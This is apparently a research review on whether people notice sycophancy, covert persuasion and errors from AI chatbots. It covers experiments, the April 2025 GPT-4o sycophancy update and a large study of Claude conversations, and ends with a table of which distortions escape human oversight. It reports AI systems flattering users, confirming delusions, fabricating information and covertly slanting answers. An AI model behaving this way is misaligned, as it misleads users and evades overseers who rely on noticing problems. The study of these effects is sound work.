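E[p(h|d₀,d₁)] = p(h|d₀)

Suppose half of a group of managers tell the AI that the software is to blame, and the other half tell it that the software makes no difference. After one example each, the first half's average belief that the software is to blame rises to 58%, and the second half's falls to 42%. The managers grow more certain of whatever they happened to suggest, but the group's average is still 50%, no closer to the truth.

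This result holds only if people suggest hypotheses as often as the evidence supports them. If all the managers blamed the software, their average belief would rise to 58% after one example and keep rising, so the group would move away from the truth.

To test the model, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone started with 2-4-6 and suggested a rule, and the AI then showed them further sequences. The true rule was simply that all three numbers were even. Someone who suggested "increases by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both their rule and the true one, or 2-8-14, which fits only the true one. After three rounds, the results were:

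| How the AI chose sequences | Discovered the rule | Change in confidence (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the user's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the user's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

In a fifth group, the AI had instructions to praise the user's thinking but none about which sequences to show, and 11.8% of users discovered the rule.

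People who used the default chatbot discovered the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, and became slightly more confident. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they realised that they didn't know it. Contradicting the user's hypothesis did not help significantly more than confirming it, so examples seem to help when they are independent of what the user thinks. Contradiction may not have helped more because a sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out "increases by two" but still suggests a constant step.

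The experiment did not directly test whether people suspected that the AI was choosing sequences to suit them. Anyone who realised this should not have become more confident, so the rise in confidence suggests that many people did not realise it. The fall in the random group may be somewhat inaccurate, because 16.1% of that group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose sequences fitted their hypothesis. But the missing ratings could hardly explain a gap of more than 60 points.

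### When flattery makes people suspicious

Some users notice when an AI flatters them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT users describe becoming suspicious when it praised ordinary questions in superlatives. Others tested it on something they could judge for themselves, such as the quality of their own writing, or compared its answers with books, search results and other chatbots. Some pretended to be a different person. Most of these methods give users independent evidence, which a sycophantic answer does not provide. These accounts come from people who noticed the flattery, so they don't show how many others miss it.

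Flattery is also easier to notice when it is extreme, as it was in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Users may notice milder flattery only when they change what they say about the same piece of work. When Naveed and Fain told the baseline version that they really liked a text, its feedback was more positive than it was without the remark in 94.7% of cases, leaving out ties. When they said they really disliked the text, the feedback was more positive in only 2.2% of cases. A writer who submitted the same poem with each remark would probably see the difference.

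Knowing that chatbots flatter people doesn't necessarily help users notice it in a particular conversation. When Bo and colleagues asked their 24 students about chatbots in daily life, twelve described inconsistent answers from an AI that was trying to agree with them. Four of those twelve had noticed the sycophancy in the experiment, compared with three of the other twelve. There is no sign in this very small sample that general awareness made much difference.

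Students also reacted differently to an agreeable tone. Two said a friendly chatbot encouraged them to ask questions, while three treated an upbeat, agreeable tone as a sign that the answer might be wrong. One of the three said "the agreement makes me take things with a grain of salt". Yet the same student thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it bad questions.

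## Evidence from AI systems in everyday use

Most experiments so far gave people an unfamiliar AI for a single session and a task someone else chose. In everyday life, people choose their own topics and return to the same assistant for months. Research on everyday use is harder to interpret because researchers rarely know which answers were distorted.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued against its users

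One field experiment avoids this problem because the researchers ran the chatbot themselves. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chat service with web search and voice conversations and recruited American voters to use it. After participants had used the service normally for at least four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

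For 1,422 of them, the chatbot received hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. Over the next eight weeks, it did this whenever a conversation about jobs, money or a similar topic gave it a natural opening. The instructions limited it to a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. Everyone else used the same chatbot without these instructions. As part of the final survey, the researchers also assigned 632 of these other users to have one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, and 81% of them answered the survey.

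| Difference from the control group | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Support for a UBI of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| "Trying to persuade me", in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| "Felt biased", in standard deviations | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The covert effect on attitudes was barely statistically significant, and the one-point shift in support was not significant. The true shift in support could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 3.7.

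The last two rows show whether people noticed. The gap between the groups in standard deviations is a rough estimate of d', so d' was only about 0.13 for the covert chatbot. If one person were picked at random from the covert group and one from the control group, the person from the covert group would give the higher rating of the chatbot's intent to persuade only about 54% of the time. For the open conversation, the figure is 86%.

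Velez and colleagues conclude that participants noticed even this restrained treatment. Some of them probably did, but average ratings don't show how many. The covert group's average for "trying to persuade me" was 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale. That could mean 13% of people raised their rating by one point, or about 4% raised it by three. The statements also didn't mention UBI, so someone could agree that the chatbot was trying to persuade them without identifying what it was promoting.

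Participants had more reason to be alert than ordinary users. They knew they might encounter persuasive information, and they answered a survey question about UBI every week. The control group had the same warning and questions, so these can't explain the difference between the groups by themselves, but they may have made the chatbot's remarks easier to notice.

However, 40% of the covert group had nothing to notice, because the chatbot never mentioned UBI to them. The covert chatbot raised the share of people who encountered at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If only those people's ratings changed, the gap among them was about 0.25 standard deviations. This is similar to the d' of 0.2 for the chatbot that concealed its promotion of sponsored books, although the questions were different.

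### What the small effect means

These results seem to suggest that people needn't worry much about influence they fail to notice, because the covert arguments had little effect and the conversation that changed people's minds was obviously persuasive. But noticing the influence offered limited protection. People who had the open conversation were far more likely to call the chatbot biased, and it still moved their opinions ten times as much as the covert arguments did.

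The experiment also didn't compare covert and open versions of the same argument. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words in the covert conversations and 212 in the open one. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some people in the covert group had last read about UBI weeks earlier.

An earlier test on the same platform shows that a concealed slant can shift attitudes when people discuss a topic directly. Velez and colleagues paid 4,423 users to talk to the chatbot about social media. The chatbot had secret instructions to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect in the main experiment. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine.

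Covert arguments about UBI were short and rare. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because adjusting for people who never encountered an argument only doubles it, to 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings also received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded.

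A company that slipped occasional remarks about one policy into unrelated conversations would therefore probably achieve little, although Velez and colleagues point out that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. The company could raise the subject more often or argue harder, but more users would then notice. The concern is greater when users bring up the subject themselves, such as by asking which product to buy, because the chatbot already has an opening.

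Suspicion may also lead some users to leave. People in the covert group were slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it to a friend (by 0.11 standard deviations each), although they trusted it about as much as the others did. They also sent about as many messages, but the researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week, so this doesn't show whether they would have kept using it without payment.

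### Reality distortion in 1.5 million conversations

An AI can mislead people without being told to. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations.

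One of the things the team measured was "reality distortion potential", which means that a conversation could lead the user to form distorted beliefs about reality. A small Claude model first removed conversations where this was very unlikely, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest. The approximate frequencies below come from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it:

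| Level | What the AI did | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Flattered the user or left a minor factual error uncorrected | 1 in 60 |
| Moderate | Validated questionable beliefs, left misperceptions unchallenged or gave biased information | 1 in 245 |
| Severe | Confirmed delusional beliefs or gave fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 |

Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them at this rate.

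These ratings describe conversations that could mislead someone. Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that users had actually adopted a false belief, such as stating the belief or acting on it. They found such evidence in 0.048% of conversations, about a tenth of those the model rated moderate or severe.

The most common cause was sycophantic validation. The AI rarely invented information outright. Typically, users asked for confirmation, received it and built further claims on it. In Anthropic's example, someone with relationship problems asks whether their partner is manipulative, and the AI accepts their interpretation without question. In one group of about 50 cases, people came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the beliefs when the conversation ended.

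### Why users' approval is hard to interpret

To find out how users felt about such conversations, the team analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average when a conversation had moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, and also when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. They did so less often than average when they appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

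Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that people can develop distorted beliefs without realizing it. This is likely true, but the ratings partly result from how the team identified these cases. The signs that someone had adopted a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which satisfied users make, while the signs that someone had acted against their values included regret, which dissatisfied users express. A user who saw through the flattery and ignored it would not appear in either group. The ratings therefore show that people can approve of a conversation that misleads them, but not what proportion of users fail to notice.

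Using a model to classify the conversations adds uncertainty. In a test against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Severe cases are also rare, so even a low error rate could inflate their count. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, these errors would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases it reported. The model could also miss cases, and the first filter discarded about a tenth of the conversations that the researchers wanted to keep.

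The model's judgments were also based only on the conversation, which could not establish whether the partner really was manipulative. Claude models served as both chatbot and judge, and they may share blind spots. For example, the judge will not flag a mildly flattering answer if it classes such answers as reasonable. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

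Users' approval had already misled another developer. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that earned a thumbs up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

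Before the release, OpenAI had evidence from three sources:

- Automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases specifically measured sycophancy.
- A small number of users tried the model, and their ratings and usage suggested that they liked it.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

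OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed the expert testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had noticed a problem but had not identified it, so their doubts were easy to overrule.

In the trial, OpenAI measured whether ordinary users liked the model, so the results don't show that they failed to notice its flattery. Some may have noticed it and enjoyed it, and others may have disliked it but been outnumbered. Similarly, Naveed and Fain's participants rated sycophantic versions of a chatbot about as highly as the ordinary one.

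OpenAI finished rolling out the new version on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

It is less clear who noticed the problem. OpenAI says it was monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but doesn't say how much each contributed. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it thanked everyone who had spoken up. Some users were deliberately testing the model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines that celebrated hunger. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone complained of "absurd, unearned praise", but they were responding to OpenAI's announcement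 and may not have noticed the problem independently.

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If only one in 100,000 had complained, OpenAI would have received 5,000 complaints. The public can therefore expose a problem within days even if almost every user misses it. But millions may have noticed and said nothing.

OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. The flattery after the update was extreme and sudden, so regular users could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. They would have no such comparison if a model had always been mildly sycophantic, so steady sycophancy, like that of the 11 models Cheng and colleagues tested, is less likely to cause an outcry.

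### Errors in news answers, and how far people trust them

Expert reviewers can look for distortions that users don't report. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed 2,709 answers to news questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. According to DW (2025), reviewers did not know which assistant had written each answer.

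They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, such as a missing link or a source that did not support the claim, so not all of these answers would necessarily have misled a reader. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers, and 14% lacked important context. Excluding sourcing, the share of answers with significant problems ranged from 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup to 48% for one about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

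When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio programme as fact. A crude remark about Musk's arm in the answer might have made a reader suspicious, and a reader who clicked the link would have found an unrelated video from a British newspaper. But Gemini had also slightly changed a quotation from the programme, and only someone who had the original words could have caught that.

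The review didn't include answers written by people for comparison, so we don't know how often the journalists would have found fault with those. The journalists were also judging how competitors for their audience had used their own organisations' work, which may have made them stricter. The figures are too old to describe current assistants. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% between two rounds of research. The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

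Many people trusted AI summaries in the same period. In a May 2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults, described in BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, just over a third said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, as did almost half of those under 35. If a fifth of answers had significant accuracy problems, someone who asked ten news questions had about a 90% chance of getting at least one such answer. The people who trusted AI completely may have missed these errors, but these figures don't show that they did.

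However, many of them may never have asked an AI about the news, since the EBU cites 7% as the share of online news consumers who used AI assistants to get news. Their trust may have come from other uses, or from no experience at all. Not everyone trusted AI. YouGov's *Do the British public trust search engine AI summaries?* found that 38% of British adults wanted fewer AI summaries in search results, and only 18% wanted more. But people can dislike these summaries for many reasons, so this is not evidence that they had noticed errors.

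Asking people how often they spot errors would not show what share of the errors they catch. Suppose one person reads 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and notices two of the errors. Another reads 100 answers, two of them wrong, and notices both. Both people would truthfully report spotting two errors, although the first caught 10% of them and the second caught all of them. Either might also count a correct answer they mistook for an error. To interpret such reports, researchers would need to know which answers each person had received.

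People who notice an error may also blame the wrong organisation. According to a survey by the BBC and Ipsos, people who see errors in AI summaries of the news blame news providers as well as AI developers. In the same survey, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. A reader who thinks Radio France made the mistake in the quotation Gemini altered has noticed an error without realising that the AI introduced it.

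### Distortions that nobody reports

Complaints and public incidents come only from distortions that someone notices. If N is the number of distortions, q the share that users notice and r the share of noticed distortions that they report, the expected number of genuine reports is:

R = N × q × r

The same number of user reports can come from a few obvious distortions or many subtle ones. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 grossly flattering answers and 50,000 slightly slanted ones. Users notice half of the flattering answers but only one in 500 of the slanted ones, and they report 2% of what they notice. The company would receive ten complaints about flattery and two about slant, although slanted answers were 50 times as common.

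A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system is accurate, particularly when the possible distortions are omissions, slant or agreement that users welcome. It isn't evidence of a hidden problem either, since an accurate system would also receive few complaints. The records of the GPT-4o update show that users can expose a sudden, extreme change, but not whether smaller changes went unnoticed.

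Selection can also make trends misleading. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions became more common in their feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. They suggest one possible explanation is that better models made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people submitted feedback about such mistakes and other conversations made up a larger share. The rise might then reflect a change in what people chose to rate. Users who become suspicious and leave would lower the figures, since their later ratings would be missing.

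Estimating q requires a count of distortions that doesn't depend on users noticing them. The broadcasters' journalists produced such a count for news answers, but BBC and Ipsos surveyed people about AI summaries in general, not about those answers. Researchers could show the reviewed answers to ordinary readers, without the journalists' verdicts, and ask them to mark anything that seems wrong. This would provide both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Giving only some of the readers the cited sources would show how much being able to check them helps.

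## Trials of warnings, labels and other aids to detection

A warning or label can make people better at detecting distortions, but it can also just make them more suspicious or weaken an AI's influence without improving detection. Many trials can't separate these effects because they measure only whether people followed the AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people handle AI errors, nearly all of which measured reliance. It classes only two as examining whether people were sceptical of an answer in the first place.

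### Warnings about errors in a medical task

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, collected enough data to distinguish sensitivity to the AI's errors from general suspicion of it. In three experiments, participants played doctors diagnosing a made-up disease from pictures of tissue. For half of them, a sample with more dark cells than light ones meant that the patient was ill. An AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 samples and got 10 wrong, all of them samples in which one colour had a narrow 60/40 majority.

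In the first experiment, one group of students learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another learned that 80% were correct, and a third received neither figure. The second experiment tested a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment repeated this warning with new participants and added a group who worked without the AI.

To calculate d', we count overruling the AI as an alarm. H is the share of wrong recommendations that people overruled, and F is the share of correct recommendations they overruled on the mirror-image samples, where the other colour had the 60/40 majority. The values again come from group averages.

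| Experiment and message | Wrong advice overruled (H) | Correct advice overruled (F) | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no information | 71% | 5% | 2.2 |
| 1, "80% correct" | 80% | 6% | 2.4 |
| 1, "20% wrong" | 87% | 7% | 2.6 |
| 2, no warning | 70% | 6% | 2.1 |
| 2, general warning | 83% | 6% | 2.5 |
| 3, no warning | 65% | 3% | 2.3 |
| 3, general warning | 68% | 5% | 2.1 |

In the first two experiments, warned participants rejected more of the bad advice but hardly any more of the good advice, so the warnings seem to have helped them tell bad advice from good. In the third, the same general warning made no significant difference while the AI was on.

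Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. Their data support stating the error rate over saying nothing, but they found no significant difference between stating the error rate and stating the accuracy.

Knowing how often the AI was wrong did not by itself help people catch its errors. In the first experiment, the students who received no information estimated the error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups. Yet they followed its bad advice more than the other groups did. In the third experiment, 81% of the unwarned participants said they had detected errors in the AI's recommendations, but they misclassified 35% of the samples on which it was wrong. People without an AI misclassified 4% of those samples.

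The researchers then switched the AI off to see whether people would keep making its mistakes. In the second experiment, warned participants made about half as many of those mistakes as unwarned ones (14% against 28%). In the third, the rates were 15% for warned participants, 24% for unwarned ones and 6% for people who had never had the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning gave some lasting protection, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups in the third experiment did not differ significantly, so it adds little support.

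### A warning that also blocked accurate corrections

A warning can reduce an AI's influence even when the AI is right. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. Each person discussed a misconception with ChatGPT, which was told to persuade them of the view most economists hold while remaining truthful.

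Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favouring the party they opposed. A stronger warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale without a warning, by 0.93 after the lighter warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one. The researchers estimated that the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28% respectively. Among people who had strongly believed the misconception, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% after the stronger one.

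These warnings reduced the chatbot's persuasion by 28%, but the chatbot was correcting misconceptions. The same drop would have looked like a success if it had been spreading them. Because the experiment included no misleading chatbot, it can't show whether the warnings improved detection.

The stronger warning seems to have worked by prompting people to argue back. In the conversations, those who received it wrote more and argued more, and they showed little sign of dismissing the chatbot or losing interest. Arguing back is useful against a bad argument, but these participants were defending a mistake. The warning also left most of the chatbot's influence intact, as did a "Sponsored" label on books a chatbot was promoting to shoppers.

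### Why some warnings work and others fail

Other trials of warnings also gave mixed results. Blanchard and colleagues describe one in which medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes were no less likely to follow its diagnoses. In another, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) reports that a warning helped people detect false statements by a language model without making them doubt genuine ones. Even with the warning, they caught only 32% of minor fabrications and 57% of major ones.

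Specific warnings seem to work better. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people were better at checking for errors and relied on AI more appropriately in three tasks when they had a description of where the system tended to fail. With such a description, people know which answers to examine. Similarly, in Schooler and colleagues' experiments, people judged witnesses' descriptions slightly better when they had a short list of differences between real and suggested memories.

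But specificity can't be the whole explanation, because the same general warning worked in Vicente and Matute's second experiment and not in their third. Warnings may also work better when people can check the answer on the spot. Participants in the tissue task could do so by looking again, since everything they needed was on the screen. The warnings about biased autocomplete may have had no effect because there is no correct opinion on the death penalty to compare the suggestions with.

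The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong annotations when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI.

A warning probably improves detection only when it tells people where to look and they can easily check what they find there. Otherwise, it may only make them trust everything less. The partisan warning fits this pattern, since it gave people a reason to resist but didn't help them judge the economics. None of these trials varied both conditions in one experiment, so this explanation has not been properly tested.

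### Marking biased words

Hinterreiter (2026), in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, tested whether highlighting suspicious passages teaches readers to find biased wording by themselves. The 214 participants first read nine short news statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Six groups each had a different visual aid, and a control group had none. All participants then read six new statements about abortion, without aids, and clicked on the words they considered biased.

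Three researchers had already labelled the biased words. Two measures compared the participants' choices with these labels. One was d', and the other was F1, which combines precision (P), the share of clicked words that were biased, with recall (R), the share of biased words that people clicked:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Aid in the first part | Average F1 | Average d' |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.96 |
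| Bar showing the share of biased words | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Political leaning of the outlet | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Mix of positive and negative language | 0.47 | 1.08 |
| Trust score | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Gauge marked "low", "medium" and "high" bias | 0.53 | 1.20 |
| Biased words highlighted | 0.51 | 1.28 |

Highlighting raised d', a measure of sensitivity, by 0.25 after adjusting for differences between participants and statements. Recall rose from 25% to 37% and precision from 77% to 82%, so people found more of the biased words without marking more unbiased ones. The improvement carried over to a new topic after the highlights were removed, but that test came in the same session, so it doesn't show whether the skill would last until the next day.

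The gauge significantly improved F1 but not d'. Hinterreiter suggests that people learned from it how many words to mark more than which ones. That may be right, but the gauge's average d' was close to that of highlighting, and with about 30 people in each group the study can't establish that the two aids work differently. The effect of the choice of aid was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). The "correct" answers are also debatable, because the three researchers often disagreed before they discussed their labels.

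Readers' politics affected detection at least as much as the aids did. Both liberals and conservatives were worse at picking out biased words in statements that matched their own leaning, and this agreement lowered d' slightly more than highlighting raised it.

While the bar was on display, people who saw it rated the statements as less biased than the control group did, perhaps because a mostly empty bar looked reassuring.

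An earlier experiment shows why the word-marking test was needed. In *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?*, Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues (2022) gave 985 people one biased article each, with or without a warning, highlighted phrases and a label showing the source's politics. The warning and the highlights made people rate the article as more biased, but the label did not. None of the aids changed readers' attitudes to the topic. Because every article was biased, the higher ratings could reflect better detection or just more suspicion.

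An AI system can also highlight passages in its answer according to how confident it is in them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this as part of an experiment with 4,927 Americans. Highlighting lowered trust in the answers by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. The drop was larger when the system highlighted only low-confidence passages than when it also highlighted high-confidence ones. Participants rated each answer as a whole, so the results don't show whether highlighting helped them tell which passages to doubt.

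### Telling people that an AI wrote some of it

Readers learn even less from a notice that an AI was involved. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) asked 122 Spanish speakers how much they agreed with statements about men and women. Half were stereotypes from Google's autocomplete, such as that men suppress their feelings. People had written the other half, which described well-established facts, such as that women hold fewer positions of power.

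In one condition, participants learned that an AI had generated some of the statements, but not which ones. Average agreement was 3.6 out of 5 with or without this information, and people agreed no less with the stereotypes. The information therefore neither improved detection nor reduced influence. The only change was that people spent about 0.3 seconds longer on the human-written statements, not on the AI-generated ones that needed scrutiny.

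Participants could partly tell the stereotypes from the factual statements without a label. They typically gave the stereotypes a neutral 3 and the factual statements a 4, presumably because they judged the content. A label on each AI-generated statement might have had more effect.

### Links and citations

Li and Aral found that adding references to AI answers raised trust by about the same amount whether the references were valid or were broken, irrelevant or invented. They showed people answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. The increase was small, at 0.09 points on the seven-point scale. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) also reports that citations raise trust. Links to sources should still help more than a warning, because they make it easier to check an answer.

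People who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers, so they did not ignore the links. Yet their ratings hardly differed between valid and invalid references. People were therefore poor at detecting bad references, but this isn't evidence that they accepted false answers, because the answer's text did not depend on whether its references were valid.

In an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, participants who used an AI to answer factual questions relied less on its wrong answers when it cited sources. When it gave explanations instead, they relied more on its answers, right or wrong. The result may differ from Li and Aral's because the tasks differed. Participants who had to give a correct answer had a reason to open the sources, while those who only rated an answer could treat the links as a sign of quality. If so, citations improve detection for readers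 who follow them and make other readers a little more trusting.

### Feedback on earlier answers

People might not need warnings or links if they could learn from experience which AI to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. In the first four discussions, some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. The fifth showed how much the chatbot influenced participants by then.

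When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, chatbots with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and those with a bad record 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and participants could not tell a chatbot that was always right from one that was always wrong, even after several conversations.

People learned from feedback which chatbot to trust, but not which of its claims were true. In the first experiment, a chatbot with a perfect record shifted people's confidence just as much when its final claim was false as when it was true. So if an assistant turned deceptive later, as Møller and colleagues' did, feedback would not protect people at first. Outside the laboratory, people ask an assistant because they don't know the answer, and often no one else is there to provide it.

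### A second AI as a checker

Users could ask another AI for a second opinion when they are unsure about something. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people who used a chatbot to judge the news. In three sessions over four weeks, participants classified headlines with pictures as real or fake, discussed each with the chatbot, which could search the web, and classified it again. They then judged new items without help. Half of the items were fake.

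The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items people discussed with it. People changed a wrong first answer after 81% of the conversations and kept a right one after 99%. But this was an ideal checker, because Rani and colleagues had tested it beforehand and removed the six of 55 items it got wrong. The result shows that people will follow a good checker, but they might also follow a bad one, as Jones and colleagues' participants did when they had no feedback.

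When people judged new items on their own straight after using the chatbot, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline was in spotting fakes. Their accuracy on real items stayed about the same, so there was a fall in their sensitivity, the signal detection measure of how well they told fakes from real items.

The study gives only weak support for its abstract's suggestion that AI help may degrade people's long-term ability to detect misinformation. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, but this was not statistically significant, and the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Accuracy after using the chatbot fell more steeply, but Rani and colleagues acknowledge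 that this may reflect tiredness or a temporary habit of relying on the chatbot. The study also had no group that judged the news for four weeks without an AI, so some of the decline may be unrelated to the chatbot.

People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes without its help, while those whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already reasoning well.

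### The cues that users have

An aid can work only by giving people a new cue or drawing their attention to one they already have. Some cues, such as a chatbot contradicting itself, are less dependable than they seem. Blanchard and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when inconsistencies were noticeable, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted ChatGPT more than Google even though ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent.

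Prior knowledge also helps less than expected. Jones and colleagues found that chatbots argued more persuasively for true answers than for false ones only when participants had been very confident in their first answer. The chatbots could talk less confident participants into a false answer about as easily as a true one.

The table sets out the evidence for five cues, including results from the earlier experiments.

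| Cue | Evidence that it helps | Evidence of its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Internal inconsistency | People relied less on wrong answers with noticeable inconsistencies (Blanchard and colleagues) | People trusted ChatGPT more than Google despite inconsistent answers (*The Decision to Verify*) |
| Clash with prior knowledge | True claims were more persuasive than false ones when people were very confident of their first answer (Jones and colleagues) | People followed an AI into about a third of its errors on samples that others classified almost perfectly alone (Vicente and Matute); biased wording was harder to spot in agreeable statements (Hinterreiter) |
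| Comparison with the source | With a deceptive assistant, 81% of answers were correct when people had watched the relevant part of a long video, and 17% when they had not (Møller and colleagues) | Most people who asked the assistant did not go on to open a video (Møller and colleagues); invalid references raised trust about as much as valid ones (Li and Aral) |
| A second source | An accurate AI checker raised accuracy by 21 points (Rani and colleagues); feedback helped people discount a chatbot that was always wrong (Jones and colleagues) | The second source has to be accurate, and people did not become better judges without it (Rani and colleagues) |
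| Overt sales talk or persuasion | Users rated a chatbot that openly argued with them as far more biased than an ordinary one (Velez and colleagues) | Only 22% reported bias in a chatbot that pushed sponsored books (Salvi and colleagues); the openly argumentative chatbot still changed opinions (Velez and colleagues) |

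## What user reports can and cannot do for oversight

Developers and regulators depend on these cues too, because much of the oversight of AI systems relies on people noticing a problem and reporting it. Raters compare answers during training, small groups try a new model before its release, and users complain about it afterwards. Safety teams may also read an AI's summary of the evidence instead of the evidence itself. Judging from the experiments so far, each of these should catch some distortions and miss others:

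| Where oversight relies on noticing | Distortions likely to show | Distortions likely to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings used in training | False details that raters can check or already know to be wrong | Omissions, errors on unfamiliar subjects, agreement that raters like |
| Trial groups before release | Frequent errors, an unpleasant tone | Rare distortions, slow effects, flattery that people enjoy |
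| Complaints after release | Sudden or extreme changes, errors with visible consequences | Slant, omissions, mild sycophancy that has always been there |
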